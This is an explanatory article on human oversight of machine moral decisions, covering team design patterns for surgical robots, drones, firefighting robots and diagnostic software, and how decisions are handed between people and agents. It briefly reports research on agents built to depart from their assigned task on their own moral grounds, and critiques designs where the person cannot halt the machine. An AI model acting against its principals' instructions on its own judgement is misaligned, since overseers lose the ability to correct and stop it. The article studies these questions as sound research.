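# Human oversight of machine moral decisions: who notices, who explains, who can stop the machine

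## Moral decisions, human-agent teams and team design patterns

Robots and software now take part in surgery, firefighting, triage and surveillance, where a single choice can kill someone, harm their health or violate their privacy. Human oversight of machine moral decisions concerns who recognises that a choice is a moral one, who explains the situation, who chooses, and who can stop the machine. Much of the literature comes from researchers at two Dutch institutions, Delft University of Technology and the applied research organisation TNO. They treat the person and the machine as a team and ask how to divide moral decision-making between them.

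In one of the cases in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020) imagine a complication arising while a surgical robot is operating. The surgeon interrupts the robot, intending to repair the complication. The repair would protect the patient's welfare but could leave them with a quality of life they have said they would refuse, so the patient's welfare and autonomy conflict. A surgeon acting on instinct would make the repair, but one who remembered the patient's earlier decision might hesitate.

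In the time available, someone on the team must notice that the repair is more than a technical matter. Someone must bring up the patient's wish and explain what each option would mean for the patient's later life. Someone must choose, and the robot must halt during that choice and be able to resume afterwards. The surgeon could do nearly all of this alone, but a robot with access to the patient's stated wishes may be better placed to raise them than a surgeon who is focused on the wound.

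The case concerned future robots, since surgeons in 2020 steered theirs by remote control and the machines had no autonomy. For more autonomous robots, van der Waa and colleagues assign decisions by urgency. The robot must decide how to treat a bleeding vessel if passing the decision to the surgeon would take too long, whereas disinfecting a wound can wait. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) instead assigns decisions by type of application. It puts surgical robots in a high-risk class in which AI is only a support tool and people always make the final decision, so the surgeon would decide about the bleeding vessel even when time is short. A rule for the whole application is simpler to state and check, but an operation contains many small decisions, and few are as important as the one about the complication.

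### What counts as a moral decision

Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, define a moral decision as one that affects human values, such as physical integrity, privacy, safety or freedom. They read this broadly to include decisions whose effects come later, through the actions of others. For example, software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile does not fire a weapon, but its output may lead a commander to use force. Doing nothing or passing the choice to someone else can also be a moral decision.

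Taken literally, the definition covers almost everything a surgical robot does, since every cut affects the patient's welfare. Van der Waa and colleagues therefore call a situation morally sensitive only when its moral side is important enough to justify more deliberation than an ordinary decision gets. Judging whether a situation meets that threshold is part of what they call moral supervision, so whoever supervises also determines, in practice, how many decisions count as moral.

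It is also hard to say when a machine, rather than a person, makes a decision. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a choice that people made at launch, and few would call it a moral decision-maker. Van Diggelen and colleagues then give examples with progressively less specific orders. A naval mine explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, and an uncrewed vessel attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. Somewhere along this range the machine begins to make its own decisions, but they concede that nobody can fix the point exactly. It depends on how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders, which is a matter for expert judgement.

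In this field, an agent is the artificial member of the team, either software or a robot. Most agents have no moral competence and do only the ordinary work. A partial moral agent can help with moral supervision, explanation or decision but cannot do all of them without a person. This category includes both a robot that merely repeats a patient's wish and one that recommends a course of action. A full moral agent can recognise and make moral decisions independently, at a human level or above. In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues thought such an agent could not be achieved in the short term, "if ever", which is a large part of their case for teams.

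### Direct and indirect work

To divide the work, a designer first has to list it. Van der Waa and colleagues use a distinction from the pattern language that Jurriaan van Diggelen and Matthew Johnson published in 2019. Direct work brings the team closer to its goal. Indirect work makes the team better at reaching the goal without bringing the goal any closer. In the operation, the two kinds might look like this:

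| Work | Kind | Example in the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing, deciding, acting | Direct | The robot locates tissue, selects a path and cuts |
| Moral decision-making | Direct | Someone chooses between making the repair and following the patient's wish |
| Supervising | Indirect | The surgeon monitors the robot for events that call for intervention |
| Standing by | Indirect | The surgeon does something else but will respond to a request to step in |
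| Handing over | Indirect | The robot passes on its progress, current dangers and relevant context |
| Moral supervision | Indirect | Someone watches for situations that need a moral decision |
| Explaining the moral context | Indirect | The robot restates the patient's wish and the likely effect of each option |
| Eliciting values | Indirect | Staff establish which values should guide the robot and build them into its model |

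Only the choice is direct moral work. Noticing and explaining are indirect, and the power to stop the robot is of little use unless someone is supervising. A designer who plans only the steps of the operation will therefore miss most of what the surgeon needs to choose well. Indirect work also takes time and attention, while the operation either pauses or continues without the surgeon's full understanding. Much of the difference between team designs is about who should give that time and attention.

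### Machine ethics and human factors

The approach draws on two fields. One is machine ethics, which tries to build artificial moral agents, machines that follow ethical principles. Engineers can restrict what a machine does, or where it works, so that it never faces a moral choice. Alternatively, they can build morality into its decision process, either from the top down, by programming an ethical theory, or from the bottom up, by letting the machine learn from examples and human behaviour. Some combine the two. The top-down method is difficult because people disagree about which theory is right. Abstract principles may also give no guidance in a real situation, and rigid ones may fail as soon as conditions change.

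*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives an agent a task in a setting where one person is drowning and another stands on a bridge, blocking the way to the rescue. Ethical theories can conflict in such situations even when all the relevant facts are known. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) builds moral principles into an agent's planning and acting so that it can depart from its assigned task on moral grounds. Some of these principles are based on consequences and others on duties, and they may also conflict over when departing from the task is right.

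Human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, came to the subject through accidents. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA and San José State University, traces one line of this work back to the airlines. By the 1970s, engines and avionics had become so reliable that crews caused most new accidents. One crew ran out of fuel, and a faulty landing-gear indicator fatally distracted another. Airlines responded by training pilots to speak up, check each other and shift tasks when a colleague had too much to do. Shively and colleagues want to extend these habits to automation that behaves more like a teammate than a tool. They propose, among other things, a working agreement that fixes in advance who does what and under which conditions. For example, an automated system might follow a route on its own authority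 but alert the operator and ask for confirmation when it detects a hazard.

Van der Waa and colleagues combined research on machine moral decisions and human-agent teams by treating moral decision-making as work for the whole team. They could then ask what a machine must be able to do, given what the person working with it will do, which is more manageable than asking whether the machine is moral enough. A surgeon's robot that can stop on command but knows nothing of morality may be adequate if the surgeon has time to watch it closely. If the surgeon is away from the screen, the robot needs to recognise a moral problem and explain it. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes teamwork is the right way to see the matter, so it cannot settle a dispute with someone who rejects that assumption.

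Dynamic task allocation means assigning decisions to the person or the agent during the work, based on how morally sensitive the situation is, what information is available and how much time remains.

Its purpose is to preserve meaningful human control, meaning control good enough for people to steer the system by their moral reasons and to bear fair responsibility for what it does. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) traces the phrase to the debate over autonomous weapons, where it expressed the idea that people should keep control of decisions about the use of force. The argument applies well beyond weapons. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) argues that people need control because artificial agents have no legal position,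 so people have to answer for what the agents do.

Human oversight is more commonly described in terms of loops. A person in the loop approves each action, a person on the loop watches and may intervene, and a person out of the loop has no part while the system runs. Van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026), in *Designing by Degree*, still find these labels useful for showing how engaged an operator must be. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, are much more critical of them. They argue that the image fits remotely controlled robots because signals travel from sensors to a controller and back to the robot's motors, and a person can join that circuit. Most software that supports decisions has no such return path. Calling a person "in the loop" of such a system doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether the intervention changes anything.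 This criticism is fair, and it also applies to the surgeon, who might approve every step of an operation without ever learning of the patient's wish.

### The surveillance drone

The Dutch researchers' other recurring example is a surveillance drone. Van der Waa and colleagues split its task into searching an area for a person who behaves suspiciously or fits a description, profiling that person from their appearance and movements, and warning them. Profiling sacrifices some privacy, but declining to profile may sacrifice safety. An error may be minor, such as a needless video recording or a missed shoplifter, or serious, such as force against an innocent person or a missed terrorist attack. The time available to decide also varies widely, from almost none when a person is about to attack someone to plenty when the decision is where to patrol on a quiet day.

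Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a military version in which a drone is surveying an area at low altitude, as planned, when civilians unexpectedly appear below. Staying low allows a thorough inspection, but climbing would give the civilians more privacy. The supervisor can choose on the spot or decide before take-off by forbidding low flight over civilians, in which case the drone only carries out that decision.

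Patients can usually state their wishes before an operation, but nobody has asked the people under the drone what they would accept. One operator may also have to watch several drones, and the more there are, the less the operator understands what each one is doing.

### Team design patterns and how to read them

Design patterns come from architecture, where Christopher Alexander observed in the 1970s that builders keep meeting the same problems and that good solutions to them have a common core. A team design pattern applies this idea to people and agents as a reusable description of who does what in the team. Van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, stress that a design pattern offers a general approach to a recurring problem, which designers adapt to their situation.

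A pattern usually fills a one-page table with a name, a short description, a diagram, the requirements for the person and the agent, and the expected advantages and disadvantages. The requirements are often the most informative part. For example, if a pattern requires the person to predict morally sensitive decisions in time, a hospital can ask whether its surgeons could do that.

The diagrams show people and machines as small figures lifting blocks, which represent pieces of work. Figures that lift a block together do that work jointly. In the notation of van der Waa and colleagues, blue blocks are ordinary work and red blocks are moral work. A solid fill means the work is direct, and a patterned fill means it is indirect. Each frame shows one division of labour. An arrow between frames marks a change in that division, and a dashed arrow from a figure to that arrow shows who starts the change.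 Van Diggelen and colleagues draw people as round figures and machines as angular ones, and add a heart to figures capable of moral work.

The example of the drone over civilians is drawn in two frames. In the first, an angular figure lifts a blue block, which represents the surveillance flight, while a round figure monitors whether the flight has become morally sensitive. In the second, after the arrow, the round figure lifts a red block, which represents the choice of altitude. The drawing doesn't show how long the switch takes or what the supervisor knows at that moment, so the text of the pattern has to cover both.

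The colour notation has changed. In van Diggelen and Johnson's original language, as reproduced on a TU Delft wiki page titled *Team Design Patterns*, dark red marked direct work of any kind, pale red marked indirect work, and grey marked work unrelated to the team's goal. A reader who moves from the older diagrams to the moral ones could easily mistake every red block for a moral task.

*Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, by van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, applies the patterns to software that predicts diabetes diagnoses and may be less accurate for some ethnic groups. In one pattern, a human developer checks the predictions for accuracy and fairness. If the balance between them is wrong, the developer starts a takeover, in which the machine stops and the developer changes the model. In another pattern, the machine checks itself against limits that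 people have set. If it exceeds one, it starts a handover and explains which one. The developer is free for other work until a handover, but unfairness that the limits don't capture may go unnoticed.

Even if people can read the patterns, the patterns may not work well. Van der Waa and colleagues describe team design patterns in general as proven solutions, but they presented their own four, which range from a person making every moral decision to an agent making them all, as illustrations that had yet to be evaluated. An earlier set of patterns for disaster response was more explicit, with each labelled "proto" while under construction or "grounded" once it had support such as an experiment, according to TU Delft's *Team Design Patterns*.

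Van Stijn and colleagues tested the patterns' readability with a questionnaire sent to thirty researchers and developers at TNO, of whom twenty replied. Most found the patterns understandable, whatever their discipline. The seven-step handover pattern scored lower than the four-step takeover pattern, though with so few respondents the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The sample came from the researchers' own network, at an institute that helped develop the notation, so outsiders may well find the diagrams harder to understand. When asked whether the patterns would lead to appropriate moral decisions, respondents most often chose "neutral". They said they could hardly judge this so early in the design, without knowing how the patterns would be implemented.

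## Four ways to divide a moral decision between a person and an agent

The four patterns that van der Waa and colleagues proposed in 2020 form a sequence in which the agent takes over, step by step, work that was too demanding in the pattern before. The agent always does the ordinary task, such as cutting tissue or flying a search route. The other jobs are divided like this:

| Job | Human moral decision maker | Supported | Coactive | Autonomous |
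|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the task | Person | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Moral supervision | Person | Person | Agent | Agent |
| Starting the switch to a moral decision | Person | Person | Agent | No switch |
| Explaining the moral context | Nobody | Agent, once interrupted | Agent, after the handover | Nobody |
| Making the moral decision | Person | Person | Person and agent together | Agent |
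| Halting the work | Person, at any time | Person, at any time | Agent, when it calls the person | No provision for a person to halt it |
| Moral competence the agent needs | None | Partial | Partial | Full |

### Human moral decision maker

In this pattern, the person monitors the task and watches for upcoming moral decisions. When they see one, they stop the agent, make the decision, and let the agent resume. The person must predict morally sensitive decisions in time and understand their moral implications. The agent needs no moral competence, but it must be able to stop and restart at any moment.

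The surgeon would therefore watch the robot on a screen throughout the operation. When the complication appears, the surgeon stops the robot and decides whether to make the repair. The surgeon also has to remember the patient's wish about quality of life, because this pattern includes no reminder of it.

The weak point is the surgeon's attention. Someone with too much to watch loses track of the situation and decides badly. Someone with too little to do becomes drowsy or distracted and may miss the decision, in which case the robot carries on and makes the choice by default. When one operator has too many drones to follow, the team profiles and warns too many people or too few.

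Van der Waa and colleagues see an advantage in making the person responsible for every moral decision, made or missed. They also warn that a badly applied version could turn the person into an "ethical scapegoat". The advantage and the danger are hard to separate, because an operator with too many drones still takes the blame for choices they never saw.

### Supported moral decision-making

To reduce the load on the person, van der Waa and colleagues have the person watch only for morally sensitive situations and not monitor the task itself. But someone who hasn't followed the task knows too little to decide well when they step in, so the agent explains the situation once the person interrupts it. The agent must therefore be a partial moral agent, which knows enough about morality to select what the person needs to hear. It must still be able to halt and resume at any time.

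Van der Waa and colleagues wrote the case of the patient's wish for this pattern. After the surgeon interrupts, the robot restates the wish and explains the options, and the surgeon chooses.

The example makes the pattern look a little better than it is. The person is supposed to notice that a moral decision is needed and then take over. In the example, the surgeon steps in to fix a complication, and the robot detects the conflict with the patient's wish. If the surgeon had left the repair to the robot, the pattern would not have required the robot to mention the conflict. A robot that can detect the conflict after an interruption could presumably also detect it before one, and the coactive pattern relies on this ability.

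The explanation can also push the surgeon towards one option, even if nobody intends it to. Van der Waa and colleagues fear a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be held responsible for the result. *Robots in the moral loop* cites laboratory studies in which brief encounters with robots changed people's moral choices. In one, people who worked with an industrial robot were more likely to favour the greater good over a moral rule that allows no exceptions. Most of this research used short interactions and dilemmas with two options, so it shows that such influence is possible but not how strong it would be in an operating theatre.

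A more basic problem is that watching only for moral sensitivity may be as tiring as watching for both things. Van der Waa and colleagues concede this, and it seems likely, since a surgeon can hardly tell whether the next cut is morally sensitive without following the operation. In that case the pattern saves little effort, but if it does save effort, the surgeon may have too little to do and stop paying attention.

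### Coactive moral decision-making

In the next arrangement, the person no longer watches the work but is on standby and may be doing unrelated work, while the agent does the task and looks out for morally sensitive situations. When it finds one, it alerts the person, hands over the work and explains the moral context, and the two then decide together. The agent supports the decision, for example by ruling out options that conflict with its model of human values or suggesting choices similar to ones that turned out well in the past. Both need to understand the moral implications, and the agent's explanation has to be good enough for someone who has seen none of the work so far.

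In the surgical case, the surgeon might be in another room when the robot recognises that the repair could affect the patient's later life in an unexpected way. The robot calls the surgeon, who joins by remote control. It gives the surgeon information and explains its reasoning, and it may limit the surgeon's options.

The surgeon has much less control in the coactive pattern than in the earlier ones. The first disadvantage that van der Waa and colleagues list is that the person "cannot intervene" in the agent's work. The surgeon takes part only in the moral decisions that the robot brings to them. The earlier patterns require an agent that can halt and resume at any time, but the coactive pattern does not. A surgeon who happened to look at the screen and saw something wrong would have no way, within the pattern, to stop the robot.

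The robot may also fail to recognise a moral problem. Van der Waa and colleagues don't list this as a disadvantage, but van Stijn and colleagues do in their medical version of the pattern. A robot that overlooks the patient's wish would make the repair, and the surgeon might never learn that there had been a choice.

Designers could add a way to stop the machine, and in Europe they may have to, because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the overseer of a high-risk system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), this is the only place in the Act that requires designers to build in a way to halt the system, and it leaves open who may order a halt and on what evidence. A stop button is of little use, though, if nobody is watching the machine. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which uses the same drawing language, has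 the person keep a small part of their attention on the machine even when it is highly autonomous, so that they are ready to take over. Adding this monitoring to the coactive pattern would bring back some of the load that the pattern was meant to remove.

The agent also has more influence over the decision than in the supported pattern. It chooses when to call the person, what to hand over, how to explain the problem and which options to recommend. The responsibility gap could therefore widen, because the person relies on the agent for almost everything except the final choice, and has less to choose from if the agent removes options. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a trade-off in which restricting an overseer's choices can improve safety and accuracy but may weaken the overseer's moral responsibility. It still defends removing options that don't work. That is reasonable for a technique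 that would certainly fail, but if the robot ruled out leaving the complication alone, it would have made the moral decision before the surgeon arrived.

Finally, the handover takes time. The surgeon has to stop other work, learn what has happened and understand the conflict before deciding. For some decisions this will take too long.

### Autonomous moral decision-making

In full delegation, the agent does the task, watches for morally sensitive situations and makes the moral decisions itself, with no handover. Before the work begins, people state the values that should guide the agent, and engineers build them into its decision model. People return only to state their values again, after a single decision or a longer period, because human values change and the agent's behaviour may drift.

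After this preparation, the surgeon would switch the robot on and leave. When the robot met the complication, it would weigh the patient's welfare against their stated wish and either make the repair or not. The pattern doesn't specify whether the values should come from the surgeon, the patient or the hospital, although that choice could determine the outcome in this case.

The main advantage is that people can trace each decision back to a controlled process of eliciting values, provided the process captured those values properly and the engineers built them in faithfully. People may be unable to express their values well enough, and it is hard to know when to ask them again. Van der Waa and colleagues included this pattern even though they thought full moral agents were out of reach. They did so partly because eliciting values could also serve the other patterns, since a partial moral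 agent needs a source for its knowledge of values.

They suggest that the human moral decision maker and supported patterns could allow meaningful human control directly, and the coactive and autonomous patterns only indirectly. It makes sense to group the coactive pattern with the autonomous one, even though a person takes part in the coactive decision, because both depend on the agent to notice the moral problem.

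### Later patterns for moral tasks

Later designs avoid some of these faults. In a triage design from 2021, van der Waa and colleagues let the agent assign decisions but allow the person to change the assignment at any time, which the coactive pattern does not. In 2023, van Diggelen and colleagues described ten patterns. In one of them, the agent uses moral reasoning only to recognise a morally sensitive situation. It still alerts the person, as in the coactive pattern, but leaves the decision entirely to them, which removes one source of bias.

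Other patterns in that set move decisions earlier. Several people may set limits in advance, or a person may decide beforehand and then exercise control again at the moment of action. For the surgical robot, this could work better than any of the four original patterns. The patient and surgeon could agree before the operation on what should happen if the complication arose, and the surgeon could confirm or change the plan when it did.

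Work continued in 2025 with military patterns by van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, and a study by Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*. The 2026 patterns of van Tuijn and colleagues are for fleets of uncrewed naval boats and are not specifically about moral decisions, but they address the same problem. Two naval experts tried two designs, each with a fixed amount of automation, and did not prefer either one in every situation. Van Tuijn and colleagues then built a mixed design and showed it to two more experts. In this design, the system carries out routine manoeuvres by itself but asks a human to approve safety-critical or escalatory actions.

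This approval is weaker than it sounds because the accompanying interface also lets the system act when a visible countdown runs out. A supervisor who is busy elsewhere may therefore in effect consent without responding.

*AllotNet* (2026), a model for allocating humanitarian aid, instead has the machine rank households and build a queue, while a person sets the weights behind the ranking, judges the cases and can veto the machine. The machine may not reject anyone on its own. The reasoning is that technology can change aid work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but must change it slowly where a mistake means someone loses their aid. This rule is easier to apply than a test of moral sensitivity, because nobody has to assess each case to know who decides it. But the machine still has moral influence, because when aid is scarce, a household near the bottom of the queue may go without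 even though nobody has rejected it.

### Testing the patterns in medicine

The diabetes software of van Stijn and colleagues was an early test of the patterns. Making predictions fairer to an ethnic minority usually makes them less accurate on average, so someone has to make the moral choice of how much accuracy to give up.

*Moral Decision-Making in Medical Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (van Stijn, 2021) gives a fuller account, which adapts three of the four patterns and leaves out the supported one. In the pattern with a human moral decision maker, a developer watches the predictions and takes over when they are unfair. In the coactive pattern, the software checks itself and calls the developer. In the autonomous pattern, the software also corrects its own model.

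Van Stijn found that the joint decision in the coactive pattern needed patterns of its own. The software could remind the developer of their choices in similar cases, or learn from those choices and suggest a method. It could also simulate the effects of methods the developer is considering. In the most demanding version, the software decides that a change is needed, for example when its diagnoses are over 10% less accurate for one ethnic group. It then simulates every available method and recommends the best. The developer reviews the recommendation before choosing. Van Stijn and colleagues warn that a developer who trusts the software too much may hardly deliberate.

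In the survey, twenty TNO researchers and developers rated four patterns on five-point scales: the human moral decision maker, the coactive pattern, and the two sub-patterns in which the software recalls past choices or recommends a method. The coactive pattern scored significantly lower for understandability than both sub-patterns (p = 0.011 and p = 0.039). The most common scores were 4 and 5 for how well the text and pictures fitted together and for whether the patterns would work outside diabetes care.

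Respondents who rated their knowledge of ethics more highly tended to score the human moral decision maker lower on whether it would lead to appropriate moral decisions (r = −0.49, p = 0.03). Van Stijn suggests that they may have been more aware of human limits, or that people were harsher on the first pattern they saw. With twenty respondents and many correlations tested, the result could also be due to chance.

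The written comments are more informative than the scores. Several respondents objected to leaving such a decision to a single developer and wanted the developer's organisation, medical experts and legislators involved. Some who disliked giving the machine more responsibility asked for ways to take back control. One respondent asked when a machine's moral understanding counts as "sufficient", a word that van der Waa and colleagues also use throughout their requirements. A hospital can't test a robot against that standard until someone specifies what the robot must recognise and how often it may fail.

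One expert in law and ethics had so many objections that van Stijn replaced the questionnaire with a 90-minute interview. The expert argued that design should start from the law, because the law represents society's norms democratically, and that developers should settle only the remaining moral details.

The survey measured what people thought of descriptions and diagrams. Van Stijn would have preferred focus groups in which designers used the patterns together, but the pandemic and a lack of time prevented this. In other studies, people worked with agents directly. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) compared three team designs in simulated triage with 21 participants, and they argue that no design is best for every task. Van Diggelen and colleagues put eight soldiers in a virtual mission with robots, but the researchers had not yet committed to a specific pattern, so the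 trial provides little evidence about which pattern works.

### Objections to the method

Because designers can nest and link patterns, the number of possible combinations grows very quickly. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest two ways to manage this. Researchers could list all combinations of a starting set and discard those ruled out by theory, technology or testing, but it is unclear how to choose the starting set. Or they could solve one practical problem, generalise the solution and test it elsewhere, but they might never consider better options. In 2026, Van Tuijn and colleagues still describe building a coherent set of patterns as difficult.

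Patterns can also oversimplify, especially if people use them only to structure discussions and never build and test the designs. Adding detail helps only up to a point, since a pattern tailored to one hospital is harder to reuse in another. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that patterns cannot guarantee meaningful human control. The team or its organisation has to create the conditions for it, for example by making sure that a takeover doesn't surprise people. The patterns also don't define who is legally responsible.

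Researchers still disagree about whether a person and an agent form a team. Richter and Schwabe (2025), in *There is No 'AI' in 'TEAM'! Or is there?*, accept that AI lacks consciousness and human-like intentions, but think it influences decisions enough to make us reconsider what a team member is. The essay collection *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) debates the same question.

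Whether the robot is a tool or a teammate matters most for the coactive pattern. If it is a tool, it cannot share a decision, and the surgeon decides alone. Yet in *Don't blame me*, participants who had a choice divided responsibility between themselves, the AI system and its developer, although most philosophical accounts deny that computers can be moral agents. Calling the robot a teammate may encourage surgeons to divide responsibility in the same way.

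Research on software suggests a stricter test of a pattern than asking people whether they like it. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (2026) cites an experiment in which professional engineers maintained programs built with either design patterns or simpler alternatives. The patterns helped in some tasks and not in others. A similar test for the surgical robot could compare the coactive pattern with a simpler arrangement, in which a surgeon watches the operation with the patient's wishes displayed on the screen. The display would need no moral agent, and it might have been enough to make the surgeon hesitate before the repair.

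## Noticing that a decision is a moral one

Displaying the patient's wishes helps only if the surgeon or the robot connects them with the repair. When a person is responsible for moral supervision, the surgeon has to make that connection during the operation. In the coactive pattern, the robot has to make it. If neither does, nobody halts the work or asks for an explanation, because nobody knows there is a decision to make.

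### Two senses of moral sensitivity

Van der Waa and colleagues use "moral sensitivity" to describe a feature of situations, such as the conflict over the repair. Psychologists also use the phrase for the ability to notice when a situation has a moral side. An observer with little of this ability can therefore miss the moral side of a highly sensitive situation.

In 1986, the psychologist James Rest called noticing that a decision is a moral one "moral awareness". Someone with moral awareness asks which actions are possible, whom each would affect, and how those people would regard the effects on their welfare. A surgeon who makes a repair on instinct knows the options and that they affect the patient, but hasn't asked how the patient would see the result.

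Van Diggelen and colleagues build Rest's definition into their military patterns. Human-factors researchers have long held that operators need situation awareness, an accurate picture of the machine and its surroundings. In these patterns, that picture includes ethical and legal facts. An operator who knows a drone's position and fuel level, but not whose privacy it is invading, would lack part of the awareness needed for control.

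Van der Waa and colleagues divide moral supervision into three steps, adapted from Robert Sternberg's 2012 model of ethical reasoning. The supervisor recognises that something has happened, sees that it has a moral side, and judges that side important enough to call for a moral decision. Supervision can fail at any of these steps. A surgeon may miss a complication through distraction, treat it as a purely technical problem, or remember the patient's wish but dismiss it as a formality. Dismissing the wish means weighing it against the surgical repair, so even an agent that only notices moral decisions makes some moral judgements.

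### Scoring decisions in a burning building

Verhagen and colleagues simulated an office fire in which a person supervises a robot that searches for victims, and the robot has to notice which decisions are moral ones. The robot faces four kinds of decision: whether to keep searching or switch to fighting the fire, whether to extinguish a fire or evacuate people first, whether to send in firefighters to find the source, and whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim. It scores each decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. If the score exceeds a threshold, the robot hands the decision to the person, and otherwise it decides alone.

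The scores rest on human judgements. Experts from the Rotterdam Fire Brigade chose the features that mattered most for each decision, such as the temperature or the number of victims. Then 54 people rated how morally sensitive they found different versions of the four decisions, and described what would have to change for them to give a much higher or lower rating. This produced 1,153 data points. Verhagen and colleagues used them to fit a linear regression for each decision, which is a formula that adds up the separate effects of the features. The formula for the rescue decision is:

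M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D

M is the moral sensitivity score, and R is the number of minutes the building can burn before it collapses. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if the victim is far away. Each passing minute adds 0.05 to the score.

To decide where the robot should stop deciding alone, Verhagen and colleagues asked the same people how comfortable they would be if it made each decision, from −3 to +3. On average, comfort turned negative at a moral sensitivity of 4.2. The researchers then built two robots, one on either side of this value: a cautious one with a threshold of 3.5 and a more autonomous one with a threshold of 5.0. When the temperature is high and the victim is far from the source, the two robots treat a rescue like this:

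| Minutes to collapse | Score | Cautious robot (3.5) | More autonomous robot (5.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6.47 − 3.00 = 3.47 | Decides | Decides |
| 40 | 6.47 − 2.00 = 4.47 | Hands over | Decides |
| 20 | 6.47 − 1.00 = 5.47 | Hands over | Hands over |

Under these conditions, the cautious robot starts to hand over rescues when about 59 minutes remain, and the more autonomous one when about 29 remain. If the temperature is below the safety threshold, the score can never exceed 4.56, so the more autonomous robot never hands over a rescue, even when the building is about to fall. This is reasonable if a cooler fire makes the right choice obvious, but much less so if the main danger is the roof.

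The model is simple enough for anyone to check by hand. In one of the other three formulas, for the choice between searching and fighting the fire, one known victim adds 4.63 points and several add 4.65, so the score depends far more on whether anyone is inside than on how many. In the formula for the decision to look for the source, a temperature close to the safety threshold gives a higher score than one above it. People may have been rating how hard the choice was as well as how much was at stake, since the choice is easier when a fire is clearly too hot. The same formula adds more for one person in the building than for several (3.76 against 3.26), which is harder to explain.

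The evidence for the effect of time in the rescue formula is also weaker than its three decimal places suggest. In both versions of the rescue in the survey, the building would collapse in 30 minutes, so the slope for time presumably comes from the changes people proposed when asked what would alter their rating. Ratings of the same rescue at 60, 40 and 20 minutes would have been more direct evidence.

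### Missed decisions and needless alarms

A robot that watches for moral decisions can make two kinds of mistake. It can keep a decision that a person should have made (a miss) or interrupt the person over one it could have handled (a needless alarm). Lowering the threshold for handing over a decision produces fewer misses but more needless alarms, and raising it does the opposite. In the experiment, the two robots' thresholds were only 1.5 points apart, but the cautious robot gave people 71% of the decisions and the more autonomous one gave them 19%.

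Needless alarms are also easier to discover than misses. A supervisor recognises a needless alarm at once and may complain about it, but may never learn of a miss. A hospital that adjusted its robot in response to complaints would therefore tend to raise the threshold for an alarm, and the robot would miss more cases without anyone noticing. But alarms also take up attention that the supervisor needs for serious cases. A surgeon who has answered ten trivial calls may give the eleventh too little thought.

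If designers could quantify the harm of each kind of mistake, they could calculate where to set the threshold. If a miss does nine times as much harm as a needless alarm, the robot should hand over any decision that has more than a one-in-ten chance of needing a person. In general, if a miss is k times as harmful, the threshold is a probability of 1/(k + 1). The firefighting score doesn't fit this rule because it measures how morally sensitive people find a decision, not how likely it is to need a person. People's discomfort with a robot deciding also doesn't show how much harm a miss would do.

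Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no absolute ground truth about when a robot should hand over a decision. They defend 4.2 on the grounds that it comes from human judgements and that people are more likely to trust a robot that respects their comfort. Those are reasonable arguments for using it in an experiment. But 4.2 is where average comfort turns negative, so some people will have been uneasy well below it, and a fire brigade would still have to decide whose discomfort should set the threshold.

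Instructions to a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can have a similar effect to moving a threshold. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compares such models with smaller ones trained specifically to label the moral content of text. The language models overlooked much of that content unless they were told to find more of it. Such an instruction may reduce misses but can also increase false alarms, because it makes the model report moral content more readily without making it better at telling which content is moral.

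### Does noticing take less moral knowledge than deciding?

Van der Waa and colleagues assign moral supervision to a partial moral agent because they think the task requires only "a broad sense of morality", less detailed than the agent would need to decide alone. This is plausible for people. A nurse may realise that a case should go to the hospital's ethics committee without knowing what the committee should decide. The firefighting robot seems to support this too, since it identifies difficult rescues from three measurements, without assessing what a life is worth.

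However, most of the moral understanding in that system belongs to the firefighters who chose the features and the people who rated the decisions. The robot can detect only what they thought to include. Suppose a trapped woman tells the robot to leave her and look for her son. If the fire is hot, she is far from its source and the building has 60 minutes left, the score is 3.47, the same as if she had said nothing. Both robots would make the decision without handing it to a human. With a threshold of 3.4, they would hand over this case, but also every other rescue with the same three measurements.

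Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a similar case. Someone at a base orders a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, along a route that avoids sacred buildings, and on the way the drone meets a funeral procession. They take this to show that the person failed to foresee a moral risk and may have lost meaningful control. The example also shows the limits of a list of features. A drone that has only a map of sacred buildings has no basis for reacting to the mourners. To recognize that they matter, it would need fairly demanding moral knowledge, namely why people wanted to keep it away from the buildings.

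Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral tests of language models use short stories whose moral features are already plain, so the writers have done the hardest part, identifying those features, before the model begins. They therefore ran two experiments with six models, asking the models and ordinary people to identify the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, give reasons and reach a conclusion. Hundreds of other people judged which of two answers was better.

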